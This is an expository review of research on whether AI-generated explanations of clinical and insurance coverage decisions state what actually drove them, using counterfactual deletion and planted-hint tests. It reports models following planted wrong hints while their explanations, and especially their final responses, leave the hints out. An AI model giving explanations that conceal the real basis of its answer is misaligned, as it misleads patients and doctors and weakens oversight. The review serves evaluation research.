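# Faithfulness and Readability of AI-Generated Explanations for Clinical and Insurance Coverage Decisions

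## How AI systems make and explain clinical and coverage decisions

An AI-generated explanation in health care is text in which software gives a clinician or patient the reasons for a decision, such as why a scan suggests one disease rather than another, or why an insurer will not pay for another week in a nursing facility. A doctor may overrule a recommendation if the reason for it seems weak, and a patient who has lost coverage will naturally base an appeal on the reason given in the denial letter. Both waste their effort if the stated reason played no part in the decision.

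US insurers already use AI widely. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% reported using AI to decide whether to approve care in advance, 44% to process claims and 56% to manage the use of care more broadly. The paper adds that there is still little concrete evidence on how well the tools work.

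### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until the output is complete. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, and further training on human feedback steers it towards answers that people rate well. It produces both answers and explanations this way. Asked whether a patient qualifies for a nursing facility, the model may produce "no". Asked why, it generates more text from an input that now includes the case and its own "no", and nothing in the procedure forces that text to match whatever led to the "no". Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before or with the answer.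 Reasoning that comes before the answer can shape it, but the answer may also depend on factors missing from the reasoning. In the 2025 survey *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they give users.

### How an insurer reviews a request for care

Prior authorization is the approval a patient must get from an insurer before a treatment for the insurer to pay for it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, places it in a cycle with concurrent review, done while the patient is receiving care, and retrospective review, done afterwards. When these reviews assess whether care is medically necessary, they are usually called utilization review. A doctor or facility sends the insurer a request with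 the patient's records. A reviewer, often with software, compares the records with written coverage criteria, and the insurer approves or refuses the request. If it refuses, it must by law give reasons in a denial notice, and the patient can appeal. Some refusals involve no medical judgment. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, distinguishes medical necessity decisions, which doctors and nurses are supposed to make, from "administrative" decisions about the terms of a member's plan, which non-clinical employees can make.

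Prior authorization was rare before the 1980s. According to the same staff report, only 14% of employee health plans in 1983 required it for hospital admission. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and prior authorization is now routine in its private alternative, Medicare Advantage. KFF counts nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions for Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2024, and 95% of enrollees in 2026 belong to plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility.

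Coverage criteria for skilled nursing facilities show what a reviewer has to check. These facilities provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation, typically after a hospital stay. Under the Social Security Administration's *Covered Level of Care* (2022), the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, for a condition that the hospital treated or that arose in the facility, and as a practical matter only such a facility can provide it. Insurers write similar criteria into their own policies. Independence Blue Cross, for example, also requires the patient to be medically stable, and covers admission only when every criterion is met. No single measurement can show whether a patient meets these criteria. According to the Social Security Administration's guidance on skilled care (2022), the controlling factor is the level of care and supervision the patient requires, rather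 than the diagnosis or the degree of functional limitation.

### Who decides, and who writes the reasons

The basis of a decision is the set of inputs and rules that actually produced it, meaning that changing them would have changed the decision. Where to look for the basis depends on what makes the decision, and AI systems are arranged in one of three ways.

**One LLM decides and explains.** A single model reads the record and the policy, reaches a result and writes the reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced tools of roughly this sort. Claude can retrieve coverage requirements, check them against a patient's record and propose a determination, with supporting materials, for the insurer to review. The basis of the proposal is whatever in the input affected the output, together with what the model learned in training. The relevant input might be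 a line in a therapist's note, a sentence of the policy, the wording of the instructions, or a detail that nobody meant to count, such as the patient's address. No list shows how much each factor counted, so an investigator has to find the basis by experiment.

**A separate predictor decides, and an LLM puts its result into words.** The predictor is a program that turns details about a patient into a number, such as a risk or an expected length of stay. NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes a tool that uses seven risk factors to predict whether a hospital patient will need nursing care after discharge. On the insurance side, naviHealth built nH Predict, which MedCity News (2018) described as using 4 million patient records to generate an outcome report at the start of a patient's stay. Press reports later linked nH Predict to denials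 of care. An insurer with such a predictor could easily add an LLM to write the accompanying letter.

The basis then consists of the predictor's inputs and weights, plus the rule that turns its number into a yes or a no. None of this comes from the LLM, and unless someone gives it the weights, it is writing about a decision whose causes are missing from its input. An engineer could in principle write the whole basis down as arithmetic, but outsiders rarely see it. Mello and colleagues point out that predictive models provide little information about what drove a particular approval or denial, which makes the result hard to challenge.

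**A human or a fixed rule decides, and an LLM drafts the letter.** When a fixed rule decides, such as "no physician's order, no approval", the basis for the decision is the rule and the fact that triggered it. When a human decides, the basis is whatever persuaded the reviewer, which may itself have come from a machine. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recalled that insurers had insisted all final denials come from human reviewers. But the subcommittee had documented ways employees may have come under pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations. Reviewers may also be influenced without any pressure. Mello and colleagues worry that when software assembles and summarises the evidence, reviewers start with a preconceived idea of the "right" answer.

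Under the definition of basis, the software's recommendation is part of the basis if the reviewer would have approved the same patient had the software recommended approval, regardless of who signed the form. A letter that omits the recommendation is incomplete, even if the reviewer sincerely agrees with everything in it.

The reasons given in letters could also differ from the actual basis for a decision long before LLMs could write them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Humana, another large insurer, changed its templates for communicating coverage decisions in 2019, and that one of its lead medical directors valued some of the new wording for helping "to uphold a denial on appeal". Wording chosen for that purpose does not necessarily explain why a given patient was refused.

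### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Accuracy describes the decision, and the other properties describe the explanation. A diagnosis is accurate if the patient has the disease, and a coverage decision is accurate if it is the one the policy requires for that patient.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later research relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that developers train to write explanations, using ones written by people. The component learns to give the sort of reason a person would, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful.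 They think the worst case may be a reader who mistakes a plausible explanation for a faithful one, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given with it drove the prediction. A patient reading the reasons in a denial letter is in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can report only whether the explanation convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject usefulness as a measure, giving the example of an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would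 reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. They argue that claims that a model is transparent by design also need to be tested. The same caution applies to a chain of thought.

They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method would fail if a perfect match were required. Doctors and regulators need to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for the use at hand.

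Their definition concerns the reasoning of one model. A coverage decision can also depend on a cut-off that a manager chose or on a reviewer deferring to software, so faithfulness here has to mean the degree to which an explanation states the decision's basis, whether or not that basis is in the model.

Groundedness means that the facts and rules an explanation cites appear in the patient's record or the policy. A checker can verify this by comparing the explanation with those documents, without knowing how the decision was made. Some papers call this "faithfulness", which causes a lot of confusion because an explanation can cite only true facts and still omit the one that determined the decision.

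Readability is how easy the wording is to read. Formulas estimate it as a school grade level from features such as word and sentence length. Measuring comprehension, meaning what readers can correctly say or do after reading, requires a separate test with readers.

### An invented case: day 16 in a nursing facility

The patient, insurer and software in this example are invented. A 78-year-old has spent 16 days in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay and asks the insurer to cover more days. The insurer uses a predictor to estimate how long each patient will need to stay, and its rule is to stop paying once the stay reaches that estimate. The predictor calculates this patient's estimate as follows.

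| Input | Effect on the predicted stay |
|---|---|
| Average stay (starting point) | 14 days |
| Diagnosis | +3 days |
| Age | +1 day |
| Lives with a daughter | −2 days |
| Walking distance | 0 days |
| **Prediction** | **16 days** |

The insurer refuses further coverage because the patient has already had 16 days of care. It then gives an LLM the patient's record, the coverage policy and the outcome, but not the calculation behind the refusal. The LLM writes, "You can walk 50 feet with a walker, so you no longer need daily skilled care."

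The sentence is easy to read, with sixteen words, none longer than two syllables. It matches the record, in which a therapist noted the 50 feet and the walker, and the policy does require a daily need for skilled care. Most patients and families will find it plausible, because walking sounds like recovery. A specialist might question the word "so", because CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, forbids the contractors who review claims to deny one solely because a patient can walk a certain number of feet. Its manual requires them to review all the pertinent facts of each case.

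Yet the sentence is unfaithful, as the table shows. If the patient could not walk at all, the prediction would still be 16 days and the insurer would still refuse. But if the patient lived alone, the prediction would rise to 18 days and the insurer would pay for two more. Diagnosis and age also affected the calculation, but they lengthened the predicted stay. Without the 3 days for diagnosis, payment would have stopped on day 13. The daughter is the only detail about this patient that counted towards refusal, and the letter does not mention her.

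A faithful letter can be just as easy to read: "Our software predicted that you would need 16 days, and you have had 16. It would have predicted 18 if you did not live with your daughter." The patient might then reply that the daughter works all day and cannot help. The original letter would lead the patient to collect evidence about walking, which has no effect on the prediction.

The faithful version would also expose a problem for the insurer if the plan were a Medicare Advantage plan. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows such plans to use software to predict a length of stay, but they cannot end nursing-facility care based on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer needs that level of care, which the original letter implies had happened.

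The refusal may or may not have been accurate. A doctor who examined the patient might find a wound that needs a nurse every day, or might find that the need for daily skilled care had ended. In the second case, the insurer would have reached the right result in a way it could not defend.

The same sixteen words would have been faithful if a nurse at the insurer had read the therapist's note and refused because of the 50 feet. The letter would then have stated the basis of the decision, however poor a reason that was. A reader could not tell the two situations apart from the letter alone, because they differ only in how the insurer decided. A faithful letter can also get its facts wrong. If the predictor had taken "lives with a daughter" from an old form, and the current record showed that the daughter had since moved away, a letter citing her would give the real basis of the decision but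 misdescribe the patient's home.

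## Tests that change the patient's details and watch the decision

The letter about day 16 does not show whether walking affected the refusal. Anyone who can run the insurer's predictor can find out by changing the record and running the predictor again. In a deletion test, they remove a detail that the explanation cites, leave everything else alone, and check whether the decision changes. A copy of the case with one or more details changed is called a counterfactual.

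The letter fails this test because deleting the 50 feet does not change the prediction. But a test that records only "approved" or "refused" can miss details that affect the prediction. Deleting the diagnosis shortens the predicted stay, yet the insurer refuses on day 16 either way, so the tester would not notice the diagnosis's effect.

The tester has to run the predictor, because the predictor made the decision. If the tester deleted the detail about the 50 feet and re-ran only the LLM that writes the letters, the LLM's input would still include the refusal, so it would probably give another reason for the refusal, such as stable vital signs.

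This predictor returns the same number every time it gets the same record. Testing is harder when an LLM makes the decision, because its answer can vary from run to run and several sentences in a record can carry the same information. The experiments below all test LLMs, and most use exam questions instead of real patients.

### Comparing what moves the answer with what the explanation cites

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. Over 100 runs it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, which shows that gender influenced its choice.

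Their method applies the same idea to every detail in a question:

1. A second LLM (they used GPT-4o) lists the separate pieces of information in the question, which they call concepts. For a patient these might be age, symptoms and test results. It also sorts the concepts into broad categories.
2. The second LLM writes edited versions of the question, each with one concept removed or replaced and the rest unchanged. For medical questions Matton and colleagues used only removals, because they could not easily judge what a small change in a clinical value would mean.
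3. The model under test answers the original and every edited version 50 times.
4. For each concept, they calculate how far the edit shifted the model's answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. The second LLM reads the explanations and judges, for each concept, whether the explanation implies that it influenced the answer. A mere mention does not count. The share of explanations that imply an influence is the concept's citation rate.
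6. They correlate the causal effects with the citation rates. A score of 1 means that citation rates rise in step with effects, 0 means no relationship, and a negative score means that explanations tend to cite the less influential details.

The measure of shift in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For each possible answer, take its probability after the edit and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, then add up the results:

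effect = Σ p(after) × ln [ p(after) / p(before) ]

If an edit doesn't change the probability of any answer, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the effect is 0. If it shifts the model's split between two answers from 90–10 to 80–20, the effect is about 0.04, and if it shifts the split to 60–40, the effect is about 0.31. When a concept has several edited versions, its effect is the average of their effects.

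Fifty answers are too few to use this formula directly. If an option never appears among the original 50 but appears once after the edit, the formula divides by zero. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which uses related estimates to refine each one. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If demographic details rarely change the answers, for example, the model shrinks an apparently large effect of age towards zero.

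A similar model estimates the correlation in step 6. A question usually has fewer than ten concepts, and a correlation over so few points is unreliable, so the model pools information across questions. It starts by assuming that the average correlation is near zero, which makes scores from small samples somewhat conservative. It also gives each score a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

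The method can produce high scores. In a separate social-bias test, all three models tested scored 0.95 on the five questions with objectively correct answers, such as who stayed in a car when the text states who stayed in the driver's seat.

### Results on medical questions

The medical test used 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Each model gave 17,200 answers. The scores were much lower than 0.95.

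| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. They do suggest that the explanations were related to what influenced the answers, though possibly only weakly. The newest of the three models dates from June 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the models that hospitals and insurers can buy in late 2026, and the method is now more useful than the scores.

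One question in *Walk the Talk?* asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists they are fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Claude usually answered cognitive-behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. The paper's full results show which details affected that answer and which ones Claude's explanations cited.

| Detail in the question | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
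|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refuses more fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
| Low blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Claims to be fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapsed at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Received fluid in the ambulance | 0.05 | 0% |
| Anorexic | 0.04 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0% |

The most influential detail was that the patient was alert and oriented, but no explanation mentioned it. Without those words, Claude's most common answer changed to in-patient psychiatric treatment. That change may be medically reasonable, as Matton and colleagues point out, since an alert patient may have less need of a hospital bed. But a doctor reading the explanations would conclude that blood pressure and pulse had strongly influenced the answer and that mental state had played no part.

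The result at the bottom of the table also gives reason to doubt the test. In a question about treating anorexia, removing the word "anorexic" hardly changed the model's answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that the model could still infer the eating disorder from the refused meals and the patient's beliefs about weight. If so, the explanations correctly cited anorexia, and part of the low score for this question (−0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22) comes from a flaw in the test.

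Redundancy of this kind weakens a deletion test only when removing a detail doesn't change the answer. The detail may have been irrelevant, or the remaining details may have been enough to produce the same answer. A detail whose removal reliably changes the answer mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. Deletion tests are therefore better at catching omissions than at showing that a cited reason was made up.

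A larger omission occurred in a question about a confused 38-year-old with a very low body temperature, who had recently started a new drug and had slept in a cold apartment with the windows open. Claude had to identify which drug caused the symptoms. The cold apartment had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, more than three times that of any other detail, but only 16% of Claude's explanations cited it.

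### Deleting only the reasons that the model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on newer models. They gave six LLMs 150 MedQA questions and asked each for an answer and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then removed one cited concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of cited concepts met this criterion.

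The share was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They think models can reach correct answers through shortcuts, such as a memorised association between a type of patient and a disease, and then add plausible clinical reasons. They also found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer less often when the model answered the question more consistently, and they interpret this the same way.

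Shortcuts may well exist, but two duller explanations would produce the same pattern.

Redundant evidence can lower the test score of a faithful explanation. A careful doctor might use fever, a stiff neck, pain in bright light and bacteria in the spinal fluid to diagnose meningitis, but would make the same diagnosis if any one of these facts were missing. The test would give that doctor a score of zero. Clear cases have more redundant evidence, and models are more likely to get them right, so correct answers should score lower even when the explanations are faithful. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easy questions. They also list redundant cues among their test's limitations and suggest deleting several concepts together in future work.

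The other is chance. An LLM may answer the same question differently when asked again, so its answer may switch regardless of what the tester deleted. This happens more often on questions that the model gets wrong. One control is to ask the unchanged question again and count how often the answer switches. Bolla and colleagues do not report this control for the deletion test, but they ran two other experiments that give some idea of what it would show. In one, they asked each question ten times with the model's randomness setting at 0.7. In the other, they used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question without changing its clinical content.

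The table shows those results beside the deletion scores. The re-asking column gives minimum values, calculated from their consistency figures. If a model gives its most common answer in 96% of runs, two runs will differ at least 4% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Answer changes on re-asking (at least) | Answer changes on rewording | Answer changes on deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
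| MedGemma | 87% | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For OpenBioLLM, deleting a cited reason changed the answer about as often as it might have changed with no deletion. For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deletion did. This comparison is rough, because rewording alters the whole text and the deletion runs may have used a different randomness setting. Even so, some of the 23.3% is probably noise, so even fewer single deletions would have had a real effect. DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma show the clearest effect beyond noise.

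Chance could also explain why 90% of deletions changed MedGemma's answer on the questions it answered least consistently. It seems unlikely that nearly every cited concept was indispensable on exactly those questions. But if the first answer was a fluke, most later runs would return the model's usual answer, and the test would count each of them as a change.

The worked example that Bolla and colleagues print has a more basic problem, which is that two of the concepts it tests do not appear in the printed case. The case describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks which finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts, including the two missing ones, "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism". DiGeorge syndrome is the diagnosis the model inferred, and hypoparathyroidism nearly restates its answer. The example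 counts both as causal because the answer changed after their "deletion". If there was nothing to delete, the model was answering the same question again and happened to answer differently. Its answer also changed after one of three rewordings of the question, so it was evidently unstable. These two concepts are among the three counted as causal in the example's score of 0.60.

Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts, and they warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is reasonable, but the 8.8% figure adds little support for it, because a single model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly.

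The 23.3% figure is best read as the share of cited details that were enough on their own to change the answer in a single run. The other 76.7% were not necessarily invented.

### Whether prompting or training makes explanations more faithful

If explanations often omit what influenced the answer, a hospital or insurer will want to know whether different instructions would help. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, using the method of Matton and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 20 MedQA questions and 20 social-bias questions.

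Adding worked examples to the prompt had no consistent effect on the medical questions. Going from no examples to ten raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.17 to 0.21 but lowered the larger Llama's from 0.22 to 0.15. The order of answer and explanation had no consistent effect either. When the models had to answer before explaining, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.21 to 0.06, while the smaller Llama's rose from 0.14 to 0.42.

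The results for instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, were more consistent. The larger Llama model scored 0.22 with tuning and 0.08 without it, and the smaller one scored 0.29 with tuning and 0.02 without it. McMillan and colleagues caution that tuned models may simply write tidier explanations, which an LLM can grade more reliably, and that untuned models' answers change more after any edit.

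The intervals overlap in all of these medical comparisons. With 20 questions, a typical interval is about 0.6 wide, and most of the medical ones include zero. The medical results are too noisy to show which prompt to use, although McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly influences faithfulness and advise treating it as a safety control. The social-bias results are a little more suggestive. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.51 to 0.25 when it had to write its reasoning, then derive the answer from that reasoning in a separate step.

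They also identify a flaw in the score itself. A correlation ignores the overall level of the two things it compares. Suppose three details have effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and explanations cite them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the explanations present three negligible details as important. A low score can also mislead. GPT-4o scored 0.13 on the cheerleader question, but no detail had an effect above 0.04 on its answers, so the score compares citation rates with differences that barely exist. It would be safer to report the effects and citation rates, as in the cheerleader table, alongside any single score.

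### Editing the records of cancer patients

Real patient records are longer than exam questions. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) used 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. A typical file ran to about 80,000 characters. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were much newer than those Matton and colleagues used.

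The test edits a fact that ought to change the treatment and checks whether the recommendation changes as it should. For example, some breast cancers have large amounts of a protein called HER2, which certain drugs target. If the edit turns "HER2-positive" into "HER2-negative", the model should stop recommending those drugs. Turk wrote down the expected change for each type of edit before running any model. Another LLM then scored each response 1 for a correct update, 0.5 for a partial one (such as acknowledging the new fact without acting on it) and 0 for no change. The average of these scores is the Causal Sensitivity Score.

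The models scored between 0.31 and 0.47. They did best when the edit added a failed earlier treatment (0.58 to 0.87) and worst when it added or removed past surgery (0.04 to 0.17). Turk also scored the models' recommendations for the unedited cases by how well they matched the specialists' consensus. GPT-5 ranked first for matching the specialists but fourth for responding to edits, while Grok 4.20 ranked last for matching and first for responding. Turk acknowledges that with only six models, a difference this large between the rankings could easily arise by chance.

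Turk scored only recommendations, but the result matters for explanations too, because a model that keeps recommending a HER2 drug after the record is changed to "HER2-negative" cannot faithfully give HER2 status as its reason. Scores for edits to such markers ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, so unfaithful explanations of this kind could have been common.

The surgery result is less alarming than it looks because many of the edits were questionable. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the edited cases, and 37 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one reviewer, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases. Some edits added an operation meant to cure the cancer to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that sensibly ignored the entry scored 0. Other edits were incomplete. For example, the operation was deleted but later notes still described the patient as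 "post-op", so a model might reasonably treat the missing entry as a clerical error.

Turk reports that the failure remains after excluding the incoherent cases, but this leaves only 20 surgery cases across six models, and a coherent case can still contain an incomplete edit. Clinicians also did not independently review Turk's rules for what should change. The models may be bad at detecting surgery, or they may be responding reasonably to an incompletely edited record, and this test cannot yet distinguish between the two.

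### Keeping the edited patient possible

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise the same objection to machine-made edits in general. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to records of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent records. For example, an LLM might change a patient's age from 52 to 75 but leave "premenopausal" in place. No real patient would fit that record, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real patients. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of their own medical edits by hand and found errors in 10%, mostly incomplete edits or edits that altered a second detail by accident. They also found that GPT-4o rarely flagged its own incoherent edits when asked to.

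Mayne and colleagues also object to changing one detail at a time, because a model may respond to combinations of details. For example, a fever might matter only in a patient who has just had surgery.

Their main remedy is to compare real patients. They take a patient from a dataset and find others who differ in at most two recorded features. But when two features differ, a single comparison cannot show which one changed the answer. The method also requires records in a table. For ordinary text, they had a strong LLM make the edits, with an explicit instruction to keep each case possible.

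*LIBERTy* (2026) uses structural causal models, which specify how some features of a case cause others, to generate counterfactuals for tasks including disease detection. Changing the disease also changes the symptoms that follow from it, so the patient's details stay consistent. But if the answer then changes, either the disease label or the new symptoms may have caused the change. Matton and colleagues instead hold the other details fixed to measure each detail's direct effect.

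Clinicians can also check whether an edit should change the decision. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rewrote triage cases to change the patient's gender or the tone of the message, then kept only the cases in which most clinicians gave the same recommendation before and after. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage decision still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the message sounded uncertain. The drop probably reflects the wording, since most clinicians did not change their recommendation. A faithful explanation of such a decision would need to mention the patient's tone, which a letter seems very unlikely to do.

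These precautions would change how a tester checked the nursing-facility letter if an LLM had decided the case instead of the predictor. Suppose the tester runs the unchanged record 50 times and the LLM refuses 45 times. The tester then deletes the mention of 50 feet and runs the record another 50 times, and the LLM refuses 44 times. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the letter seems to have failed the test again.

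But suppose the same record also says that the patient climbs four stairs and walks to meals. Either fact would let the LLM infer that the patient can walk. The tester deletes both facts along with the 50 feet, has a nurse confirm that the remaining record still describes a possible patient, and gets only 12 refusals. The patient's mobility was therefore part of the basis for the decision, and the letter's mention of 50 feet was a fair but incomplete account of it. A tester who stopped after the first deletion would have wrongly concluded that the letter's reason was invented. With the original predictor, deleting all three facts would still give 16 days and a refusal.

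## Tests that plant a known influence and check whether it is admitted

A model may have used a detail even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged, because redundant facts can hide the deletion's effect. A planted-cue test avoids this problem because the tester supplies the cause. The tester runs a case unchanged, adds a detail such as "a colleague thinks the answer is B", and runs it again. If the model switches to B because of the added detail, an explanation that omits that detail is incomplete.

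The omission doesn't prove that the other stated reasons are false, since both the symptoms and the colleague's view may have influenced the answer. A single changed answer can also be due to chance, as in deletion tests. And if the cue has no effect, the explanation need not mention it. So it matters whether a study counts omissions in every run or only in runs where the cue changed the answer.

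### Where the method came from

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, by adding six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

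Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate was 74.8%, almost double its rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently, all of which could have contributed to the higher rate.

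The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The methods disagreed most on cases with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. A method that relied mainly on matching phrases found acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, while an LLM that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint found it in 53.9%. The first method would count reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as an independent conclusion, while the second would not.

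A patient or doctor usually sees only the final response. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the response separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases where the model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the response. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The gap may be overstated, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint.

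### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models that patients and doctors use. They ran three experiments on the same 100 MedQA questions and a fourth on questions that patients had posted online.

The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer. When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted answer 99% to 100% of the time. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

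| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted answer 80% of the time whether or not its explanation acknowledged the hint. Its explanations never acknowledged a correct hint, even though correct hints raised its accuracy from 89% to 100% and so must have caused some of its answers.

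The zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini are probably less certain than they look. Afolabi and colleagues detected acknowledgements with a list of phrases, nearly all containing the word "hint", so "the question states that the answer is B" would not count. The detector also rejects any explanation in which "although" or "despite" comes before "hint", a rule meant to exclude hints that the model ignored. This rule would reject "Although the findings suggest leukaemia, the hint says B", which openly acknowledges the hint. The researchers report that the detector agreed perfectly with human judgments in spot checks, and they describe their rates as lower bounds.

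A model that accepts the hint "the correct answer is B" is also acting fairly reasonably, because the person asking might well know. Afolabi and colleagues grant that such compliance may be unsurprising, but argue that a safe clinical system has to appraise what it is told. The explanation is unfaithful whether or not following the hint was sensible, because the hint changed the answer and a reader would think the symptoms had determined it.

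**Answer position.** The prompt contained three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B on only 1% to 2% of questions with a different correct answer, and no explanation mentioned position. Because the examples drew so few answers to B, the lack of any mention is weak evidence about faithfulness. The examples may have made Gemini avoid B, since it scored 80% when B was correct and 97% when it was not. The researchers counted only switches towards B, so they could not have detected this.

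**Deleted reasons.** Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only 10% to 12% of deletions changed the answer, probably partly because the questions repeat information. In the example they print, they blank out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the baby has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections".

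Accuracy fell for all three models after the deletions, so the deletions spoiled more right answers than they repaired wrong ones. The researchers nevertheless report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence that the stated reasons were made up afterwards. Their comparison is misleading because it uses the percentage of wrong answers repaired and the percentage of right answers spoiled, when there were far fewer wrong answers than right ones. For ChatGPT, deletions repaired 31% of 8 wrong answers (two or three) and spoiled 5% of 92 right ones (about five).

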